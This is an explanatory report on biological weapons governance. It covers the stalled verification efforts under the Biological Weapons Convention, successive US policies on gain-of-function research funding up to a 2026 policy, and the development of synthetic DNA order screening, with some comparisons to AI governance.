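Negotiations on adding inspections to the convention began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages, which would have created a small international organisation.

Members would have declared their most relevant sites, including biodefence programmes, laboratories with the strictest containment and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited randomly chosen declared sites, with about two weeks' notice, to encourage accurate declarations. If a declaration looked wrong, the organisation could have asked for an explanation and then proposed a visit. A member that suspected a violation could also have requested an investigation of a site or of an outbreak it believed was deliberate.

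In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amendments would make it acceptable. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined violator, who could leave a secret site undeclared or clean up a declared one before inspectors arrived. They also feared that inspectors would learn American biodefence's weak points and American companies' trade secrets, and that some members would use the new organisation to attack export controls.

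American drug companies' opposition drew on experience. Russian experts had toured Pfizer plants in 1994 under the arrangement with Russia, and the company did not want another visit. A visitor may learn about microbe strains and production conditions, which can be very valuable to a competitor, without learning whether the plant has a military purpose.

Supporters, including most European governments, replied that the protocol did not have to guarantee detection. A government using a vaccine plant as cover would have had to declare it, invent a convincing explanation for its equipment and repeat it to specialists for years. The draft let the host of an inspection cover equipment and limit access to sensitive rooms. Supporters could also point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors had been visiting private chemical plants since 1997 without ruining the industry.

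The Americans had the stronger argument about detection, because two weeks is long enough to sterilise a fermenter, the tank in which bacteria grow. But supporters were asking for less than the Americans demanded, and the Soviet record offers some evidence for their position. Biopreparat could not have hidden the excess capacity built into its plants in two weeks, so regular visits in the 1980s would at least have led to awkward questions. The secrecy objection is harder to answer, because so much biotechnology is commercial.

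Other governments were also reluctant, but the United States was the most open about it. When members met in December 2001, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. That autumn, someone had posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

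### A small office and an annual form

The convention's permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, an office in Geneva that opened in 2007 with three people. The 2022 review conference agreed to add a fourth. Members spend roughly $2 million a year on the treaty, including its meetings. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people and spends more than €150 million a year on safeguards alone. The main difference, though, is that the unit's staff have no right to enter a laboratory, which a larger budget would not change.

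Since 1987 governments have also exchanged annual reports known as confidence-building measures. These cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. For most of that time fewer than half the members filed one. In recent years around 100 have, a little over half. A government that files nothing faces no penalty. Nobody checks the reports that are filed, and the Soviet Union submitted them while Biopreparat was operating.

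### The new working group and the American AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer members, and decides by consensus. In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) thought that the group's December 2023 meeting had moved past the old quarrel over the protocol. He noted that investigators may now be able to use open-source information and microbial forensics, which looks for clues to a germ's origin, in ways that were not possible in 2001. He also saw a gap between what is technically possible and what governments consider acceptable.

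On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". After two decades of American resistance, this surprised people who work on the treaty. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel. He reports that experts disagree about how much AI could help, but none expects it to solve the problem alone. He advises treating the speech as a political opening, whatever the proposal's technical merits.

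Little came of the opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the US government published no plan and submitted no working paper. In December the government held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said at the event that AI could help governments fill in their annual returns, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end but didn't connect it to AI.

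Some of DiNanno's suggestions are useful. Software could compare returns with scientific papers, patents and purchases faster than four people can, and it might find a laboratory that a government forgot to declare. But it would rely on evidence that governments and companies choose to publish or share, so it could not see inside a closed building any better than a human analyst could. A government accused by an American program would also want to know how the program had reached its conclusion.

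The working group missed its target of finishing in 2025. The members' annual meeting that December lasted one day because Russia blocked the agenda. The group then made progress over two sessions in 2026. At the start of the February session, delegates had agreed about 60% of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. By the end of August they had agreed 93.5%, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This percentage measures how much text is agreed, not how difficult the issues are, and all of the agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report.

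| Subject | Dispute in 2026 | Position after the August session |
|---|---|---|
| What verification should cover | The United States wanted to concentrate on the ban itself and the duty to destroy stocks. Many others wanted to include more of the treaty. | Almost all the wording agreed, after a compromise based on Article I |
| Legal force | Some governments say that only binding measures can work. Others would mix binding and voluntary ones. | No settlement reported |
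| Export restrictions | Importing countries want to challenge refusals. Exporters want to keep the final decision. | Partly agreed |
| Decision-making | Members disagree about how far consensus should apply and what the annual meeting may decide. | Set aside for later |

According to CBW Events, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions to the draft's general direction, which the great majority supported. The United States resisted other points, including outside funding for an assistance programme and the reference to legally binding measures. Iran's only paper for the August session proposed prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities, which is understandable after the bombing of its nuclear sites. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports real progress on a scientific advisory body but expresses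 doubt that this progress was enough to finish on time.

The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even if the group agrees on the draft, the only step on verification would be for the 2027 review conference to set up another working group. Inspections would still be several negotiations away.

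### What the ban has achieved

In the 1960s the United States openly had biological weapons, but no government now admits to having or wanting them. This matters because a government that hides a weapon cannot easily threaten anyone with it, train ordinary troops to use it or openly recruit scientists to work on it. CBW Events observes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and credits the convention with a major part in this.

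Factors other than the norm probably deserve some of the credit. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, so many generals had little interest in them. They also require skills that few programmes managed to assemble. Governments with nuclear weapons, or with allies who had them, could do without biological ones. The norm therefore required most countries to give up only something of doubtful value, which is easier than forgoing nuclear weapons under the nuclear treaty.

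The lack of known attacks by governments is weak evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union kept a huge arsenal in violation of the convention for years after 1975, but is not known to have used it against an enemy. An attack might also go unrecognised. Prior notes that a deliberate outbreak can look natural at first, and even a well-informed outsider accepted the wrong explanation for the accident in Sverdlovsk.

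The absence of known attacks is weak evidence that members comply with the treaty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 50 years without a known attack would be 90% likely if every member obeyed the treaty, and 80% likely if several kept secret arsenals they hoped never to use. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should, after those 50 years, put the chance of full compliance at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. The lack of attacks doesn't support the view that the treaty is a sham either, since a successful ban would have the same result.

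Discovered violations are better evidence, but they are an unrepresentative sample. South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. Its programme and the Soviet one became public as the governments responsible were losing power and insiders were free to talk. A stable government with loyal scientists might have kept its programme secret. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia and North Korea now have offensive biological weapons programmes. Both deny it, and the convention gives nobody the right to inspect.

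## Gain-of-function research: deciding which experiments to fund

The Biological Weapons Convention bans hostile work, so it does not stop a scientist from making a virus more dangerous in the hope of preventing an epidemic. Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new or stronger properties. Most are harmless, but some make pathogens more dangerous. The United States controls such work mainly through public funding. Officials have to decide before an experiment begins whether it is too dangerous to fund, and they have changed their definition of "too dangerous" several times since 2012.

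### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. People had mostly caught H5N1 from birds and very rarely from each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) gives an estimated death rate of about 60% among human cases, compared with 1.1% for COVID-19 in one American estimate. Doctors probably missed some mild H5N1 cases, but even a much lower death rate would be catastrophic in a virus that spread easily.

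Both teams had submitted papers to journals. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them in full. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this, but the journals waited while officials looked for a way to give the details only to scientists who needed them.

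Officials never found a workable way to share the missing details only with selected recipients. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody could settle who would hold the details and decide who received them. At the end of March the board considered revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The majority thought the new versions would not immediately help anyone do harm and might help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Influenza researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the experiments resumed in January 2013.

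Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, defended the research by arguing that a pandemic was more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory, and that scientists needed to stay ahead of it. Wain-Hobson, who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the dispute began, and that such work has never predicted a pandemic. Wain-Hobson is right that the analysis should have come first, but it might not have settled the matter. As the Congressional Research Service notes, no single body collects reports of American laboratory accidents, so nobody can reliably estimate how often a modified virus would escape.

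The board had also taken up the problem very late, after the viruses had been made and Fouchier had described his work at a conference. A government that wanted a real choice had to make it when a scientist applied for the grant.

### From a list of germs to a forecast

The first general US policy came out in March 2012, as the board was reconsidering the papers. A project needed extra review if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, and also involved one of seven listed types of experiment, such as making the agent easier to spread. These two lists were quite easy for scientists to apply, but covered only dangers that officials had already thought of. They included no coronaviruses, although SARS, which is caused by one, had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

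In 2014 a series of accidents at government laboratories renewed concern about this research. In October the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. Fauci's institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. To apply the pause, officials had to predict what an experiment would do, and people could disagree about the prediction and even about the result.

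A dispute over research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China concerned this point. In an NIH-funded project there, researchers altered a bat coronavirus, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics say the pause should have covered the work. Its defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its ability to spread. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the rules that followed it applied. Whether a laboratory accident caused COVID-19 is a separate question, on which Republicans and Democrats on a congressional subcommittee published different conclusions in December 2024.

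The pause ended in December 2017, when NIH's parent department adopted a new framework for reviewing work expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen that would probably be highly virulent and spread widely and uncontrollably among people. Over the next several years, the department's reviewers examined only three projects. They saw only the proposals that the funding agency sent them, so they could not tell whether the number was low because very little research of this kind was going on. No other department set up such a review.

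COVID-19 also cast doubt on the requirement of high virulence, because it kills a small share of those infected but spreads so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the advisory board wanted reviews to also cover pathogens with lower death rates. The board had also discussed software that might identify ways to make a pathogen spread faster.

A May 2024 White House policy adopted much of the board's advice. It lengthened the list of agents and added a second category for pathogens that scientists had altered in ways that might cause a pandemic. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health explains that the policy called these "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because "gain of function" was rather vague. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules covered more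 studies than before but fewer than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists.

The 2024 policy pleased people on both sides of the debate. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of tighter control, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), though he complained that the public would learn little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who worries about impeding useful research, was also fairly positive. But some university staff who would have to apply the policy found its wording ambiguous.

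The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which required officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH began pausing projects. In July, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspension of dozens of grants (ASM, 2025). Officials took more than 14 months to replace the policy.

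### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) released its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's harmful effects worse;
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it escape detection;
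4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or rebuilding an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

These are close to the seven types of experiment in the 2012 policy. The main change is that the new policy has no list of agents. A biological agent can now be almost any microbe, infectious material or part of one that can harm people, animals, plants, food or equipment. To keep the ban from covering most of microbiology, the policy bans only research that could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". These include a surge of hospital patients that the health system cannot handle and serious losses to farming. Harm from publishing dangerous information may also count.

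Whether a project is banned then depends largely on how likely the outcome is.

| Chance of one of the seven outcomes, where serious consequences could follow | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| The researchers seek it, achieve it or run a "substantial risk" of achieving it | Banned |
| Experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood" | Possible after outside review |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special review |

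The policy gives no number for either boundary. A project can also move into the top row after it has started, because the ban covers research that produces a listed outcome unintentionally. The scientist must then stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours.

The scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either of the first two rows. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess its risks and benefits. A new national board then examines the proposals that agencies are considering for funding, normally within 90 days. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. The board improves on the 2017 arrangement because it can also check at random up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous.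 But the agencies set up the board and still make the final decision on each grant.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. According to Mondaq, false statements could also expose them to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The act also lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, so a colleague who knows about a violation has a financial incentive to report it, which few earlier biosafety rules offered.

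Purely computational research is mostly exempt. A scientist may use software to design a new pathogen, provided that no country, institution or person on a US list of concern takes part. Making the pathogen in a laboratory requires approval if it might meet the definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan had warned a year earlier that AI could open new routes to harmful pathogens. The policy responds by having a group of officials monitor the field. The exemption protects much useful work, since researchers use the same kinds of model to design medicines. But it also limits the funding rules to cases where someone plans to build the organism, and that person may not need a federal grant.

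According to a footnote, the first outcome "includes creation of mirror organisms". The molecules of living things have a consistent handedness, and a mirror organism would use the opposite one. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that it could spread without natural enemies. An article from *Science*, published in translation by the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), reports that no government has passed a law against such research and that some scientists think a ban premature. Although the policy is based on consequences, it probably had to name this danger explicitly, because it is hard to say that someone has made an organism's effects "worse" when the organism has never existed. The footnote leaves unclear how far scientists may go with mirror-image components before they are creating an organism.

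### Vague wording or necessary breadth

The health department's preparedness office says the policy replaces several complicated and subjective ones with a "single, clear standard" (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Many scientists disagree. ASM (2026) calls the line between banned research and research that needs review ambiguous, and notes that the penalty for misjudging it is high. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, said the possible ways of applying the new ones "range from too permissive to too restrictive". *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. She also said that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is the reason for doing it.

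Parts of the text support the complaint. The policy states that research whose benefits do not outweigh its risks should not happen "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition of the banned class, reviewers are to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The policy allows funding for projects in the middle row of the table after review, yet defines the safety plan they need as "not a plan on how to allow" them. It also gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing guidance, 120 days and 180 days.

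Wain-Hobson argues for a broad policy because no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do, and he welcomes case-by-case review of uncertain projects. He also thinks the scientists running the experiments should make the first judgement, because they understand the work better than any official. His point about lists is strong, given what the 2012 policy left out. It justifies reviewing unfamiliar experiments, but it doesn't justify being vague about which experiments are banned outright. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for the banned class, which would keep the policy broad and remove some of the guesswork.

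Broad review criteria can delay many harmless proposals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and that reviewers flag 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the rest. They would catch nine dangerous proposals and delay about 200 harmless ones. That might be a reasonable tradeoff if each delay lasted weeks and a single mistake could start a pandemic, but it looks worse if the delays last years.

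The pauses have been long so far. Huxiu reports that 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Tuberculosis researchers often work with drug-resistant bacteria, which may explain why officials flagged so many of these projects under the third outcome. Other paused projects studied antibodies and did not use pathogens directly. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the pauses would continue until its own guidance and the national board were in place. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November 2026, the day before the earlier deadline, showed no such guidance.

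AI companies have a similar problem when they try to define a dangerous capability before training a model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe consequences, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, so they resemble the 2026 policy more than the 2012 lists. But prediction is harder for the companies than for a virologist, because they want a general-purpose model to improve at almost everything. A government could instead regulate every training run above a certain size. That rule would be simple to apply but, like the list of 15 agents, would miss dangers outside its scope. AI developers do have the advantage that they can test a model during training and delete it before anyone else has a copy. A rule for AI could therefore depend less on prediction, if the tests were reliable and outsiders could confirm that they took place.

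### Where funding rules stop

A funding ban does little to restrain researchers who don't rely on that funding. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate that private laboratories do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. In 2022 Boston University said that a disputed study by its scientists fell outside the federal rules because it had no federal funding, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

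The 2026 policy partly closes that gap. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must now examine all its research in the field and report potentially dangerous projects each year, regardless of who funds them. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA used grants in much the same way to bring universities under common rules. A company with no federal grants is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the policy, but refusing may affect its chances of future funding. According to the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would require a new law.

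Foreign laboratories are even harder to control. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, where the government used export rules to make him apply for a licence before he sent the revised version of his paper to *Science*. The new policy bans federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, including China, and requires agencies to check safety standards elsewhere. This keeps American money out of laboratories the US government distrusts, but it also reduces US influence over them, because they no longer have to meet the conditions attached to US grants. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the policy was a step towards raising standards abroad. At home, he would rather the government invested in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research.

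Publication remains almost as hard to control as it was in 2012. Safety plans may require scientists to warn a journal before they submit a paper, and the policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review of potentially dangerous work. The policy does not set up a secure way to share sensitive details, although the advisory board's first recommendation depended on one. A funder can cancel a grant after a dangerous result is published, but it cannot retrieve the information from people who have read the paper, just as an AI developer cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded.

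## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who needs no research grant can ignore a funding ban, but may still have to buy DNA. Biologists routinely send a company the sequence of nucleotides they want (the units of DNA and RNA, usually written as letters), and the company builds the molecule and posts it to them. Anyone can look up the genomes of many dangerous viruses, but a sequence cannot infect anybody until someone makes it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step from digital file to physical material as the key point for intercepting misuse. Biotechnology therefore has a physical chokepoint too, and the usual contrast between scarce nuclear material and widely held biological knowledge is too simple.

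### What a supplier checks

Synthesis screening checks whether an order for synthetic DNA or RNA, or the customer placing it, could be dangerous. Software compares each order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent policies agree that suppliers should verify the identity of every customer. If the order contains a sequence of concern, they should also establish that the customer is legitimate and has a legitimate use for it.

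A specialist then reviews any doubtful order, and the supplier decides whether to fill it, refuse it or report it to the police. Suppliers keep records so that investigators can trace a sale later. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the American guidance from 2023, also advises anyone who passes on material containing a sequence of concern after delivery to verify the recipient and record the transfer.

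Many matches are innocent because harmless organisms share DNA with dangerous ones. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, and defined the virus as anything containing more than 85% of its gene sequence. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, note that this definition arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. Suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a serious crime.

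Reviewing matches takes skilled staff. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the radio station WNYC that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly fixed (*As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper*). A $100 review would take a tenth of the revenue from a $1,000 order and all of it from a $100 order. A supplier that skips the review can charge less and deliver sooner.

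### Two decades of voluntary rules

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had built poliovirus from its published sequence, using short pieces of DNA that anyone could buy. Specialists were not surprised, since others had shown in 1981 that DNA copied from the virus could make cells produce it. But the new work did not start with live virus. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said he meant it as a warning about terrorists.

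A few companies were already checking orders. One of the first, Blue Heron Biotech, tested a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the genomes of pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates. Blackwatch had its own database, so the company did not have to send customers' confidential sequences elsewhere. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed checking every order in this way. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and a clearinghouse to look for related orders at different suppliers.

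In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter embarrassed the industry by buying a piece of smallpox DNA using an invented company name and the address of a London house. The piece was 78 units long, out of about 185,000 in the whole genome, and the reporter had consulted scientists to make it as harmless as possible. It was far too short to make a virus, but the purchase showed that many suppliers checked only some of their orders or none at all.

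That December, the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended common screening standards and urged officials to require federally funded scientists to use suppliers that met them. An official working group preferred voluntary guidance because the government could update it easily and would not need a new regulator. Meanwhile, several supplier consortia tried to write their own rules.

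In 2009 the suppliers disagreed over how much screening should cost. A group of German firms wanted human experts to examine the closest match for each order. Two of the largest suppliers proposed an automatic check against a prepared list, which was quicker and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. In November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members still follow a shared protocol for screening sequences and customers.

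The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published voluntary screening guidance in 2010, the first from any national government according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. It concentrated on the whole genomes of regulated agents, a focus that became outdated as scientists got better at assembling genomes from fragments. HHS's revised *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) recommended that screening expand over time to cover any sequence known to help an organism cause disease or a toxin do harm.

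By 2024 most large suppliers screened their orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a company that screens, complains that a supplier that doesn't may win the order. The biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 could expect colleagues to notice a breach, but a supplier has no comparable way to know what its competitors have agreed to make. Suppliers also earn money from each order they fill without screening.

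### The 2024 framework

In April 2024 the White House adopted the advisory board's idea from 2006. The main condition, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, was that scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from companies that followed the framework. Suppliers initially had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides in an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They largely vouched for their own compliance.

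The requirements began on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, Executive Order 14292, which also suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, directed officials to revise or replace the framework. They finished 15 months after the order's deadline, and in the meantime suppliers had to guess what would apply. On 2 October 2026, Ram warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies would have to start screening on 13 October for sequences that were dangerous because of their function, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised.

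### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms. Like its predecessor, the policy binds people and institutions that take federal life-science money, whether directly or through another grant holder. They must buy only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The government is phasing in the rules over 340 days, so they apply in full from October 2027.

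| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Largely the supplier's own word | Certification, and tests by a government agency |
| Sequences to check | Each 200-nucleotide stretch, at first | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
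| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |

The lower limit of 50 would have covered the *Guardian*'s purchase. Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is that someone other than the supplier will check whether screening works. Suppliers must use a screener (the software or service that examines sequences) that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has verified. NIST will write the standards and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it. It will also test screeners and suppliers for weaknesses by trying to get dangerous orders past them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account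 of reporting by *Science*, says Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

Some of this will be difficult to test. A year before the policy came out, EBRC (2025), an American engineering biology consortium, told the government that customer checks, reports to the police and record-keeping had no measurable standards, or that there was no way yet to assess them. NIST can give a screener a set of sequences and count how many dangerous ones it finds, but it takes much more judgement to decide whether a supplier asked an unfamiliar university laboratory enough questions. NIST may also lack the money, because the policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubts that funding will arrive for so much work in so short a time.

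Violations carry much the same penalties as under the July policy on dangerous research, including liability under the False Claims Act. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to supervise purchases. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects this to create a lot of work for their biosafety officers.

### Machines in the laboratory

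Benchtop synthesizers let researchers make DNA in their own laboratories instead of ordering it from a company. This is convenient for honest users but complicates a policy that relies on suppliers to screen orders. Under the new rules, a machine must obtain permission from a verified screener before each job. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

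Gronvall points out that the rule applies only to new machines, while laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. Writing for Sentinel Bio, a funder of DNA security projects, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

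A benchtop DNA synthesizer is hard to control for some of the same reasons as an enrichment centrifuge. It is small, has legitimate uses, and lets its owner make material instead of buying it on a market that authorities monitor. But IAEA inspectors visit declared centrifuge plants, while the DNA policy relies mostly on a lock that the manufacturer builds into the machine.

### Buyers without federal money

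Private laboratories, companies and individuals who receive no federal life-science funding can still buy from any supplier. The policy says officials should apply it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but includes no mechanism for doing so. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening.

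This is a serious gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would narrow it. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains that the bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would have NIST set up a place to test biosecurity tools. It would cover every supplier selling to American customers and use audits and simulated attacks to check compliance, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge this bill with H.R. 10197 in the House of Representatives and extend the combined bill to foreign customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines.

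Major American suppliers support rules for the whole market because these would also bind competitors that do not screen. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in an open letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Regulating DNA suppliers would put little burden on the AI executives, though their concern that AI is lowering the knowledge barrier is reasonable. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can afford compliance more easily than small ones and might gain from badly designed rules. Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

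### Rules outside the United States

The *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which the UK government published in October 2024, covers both sequences and customers but is voluntary. It adds to binding laws such as the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, whoever the buyer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. A similar requirement in New Zealand has stalled because of a dispute over the same bill's provisions on genetically modified organisms.

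China and India have no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the international consortium and say they follow its protocol. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no obligation to screen.

American buyers account for about 30–40% of world purchases, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet American conditions. Mehta and Hopkins therefore think US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate fits a law covering the whole American market better than it fits the November policy, which covers only part of that market. It also assumes that foreign suppliers will apply the American checks to their other customers.

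Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If 80% screened, a buyer who chose a supplier at random would probably be screened, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid checks altogether. The funder therefore also wants governments and companies to avoid disclosing which suppliers are lax.

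### AI and the sequences that software misses

Most screening software looks for similarity to known pathogens and toxins. It works less well on a sequence that functions like a known danger but looks different, and AI has made such sequences easier to design. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 tested this on computers. The Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that some protein sequences redesigned by AI escaped some of the screening software. The researchers did not show that any of the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

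The study is evidence of a real weakness in the software, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely an attack is, because an attacker would still have to make a working protein and use it. The quick repair is reassuring, though it depended on researchers finding the problem first and on companies being willing to act. A fix doesn't help suppliers that never update their software. Regular maintenance needs money, which voluntary schemes have often lacked. An early consortium of suppliers became inactive because it depended on volunteers.

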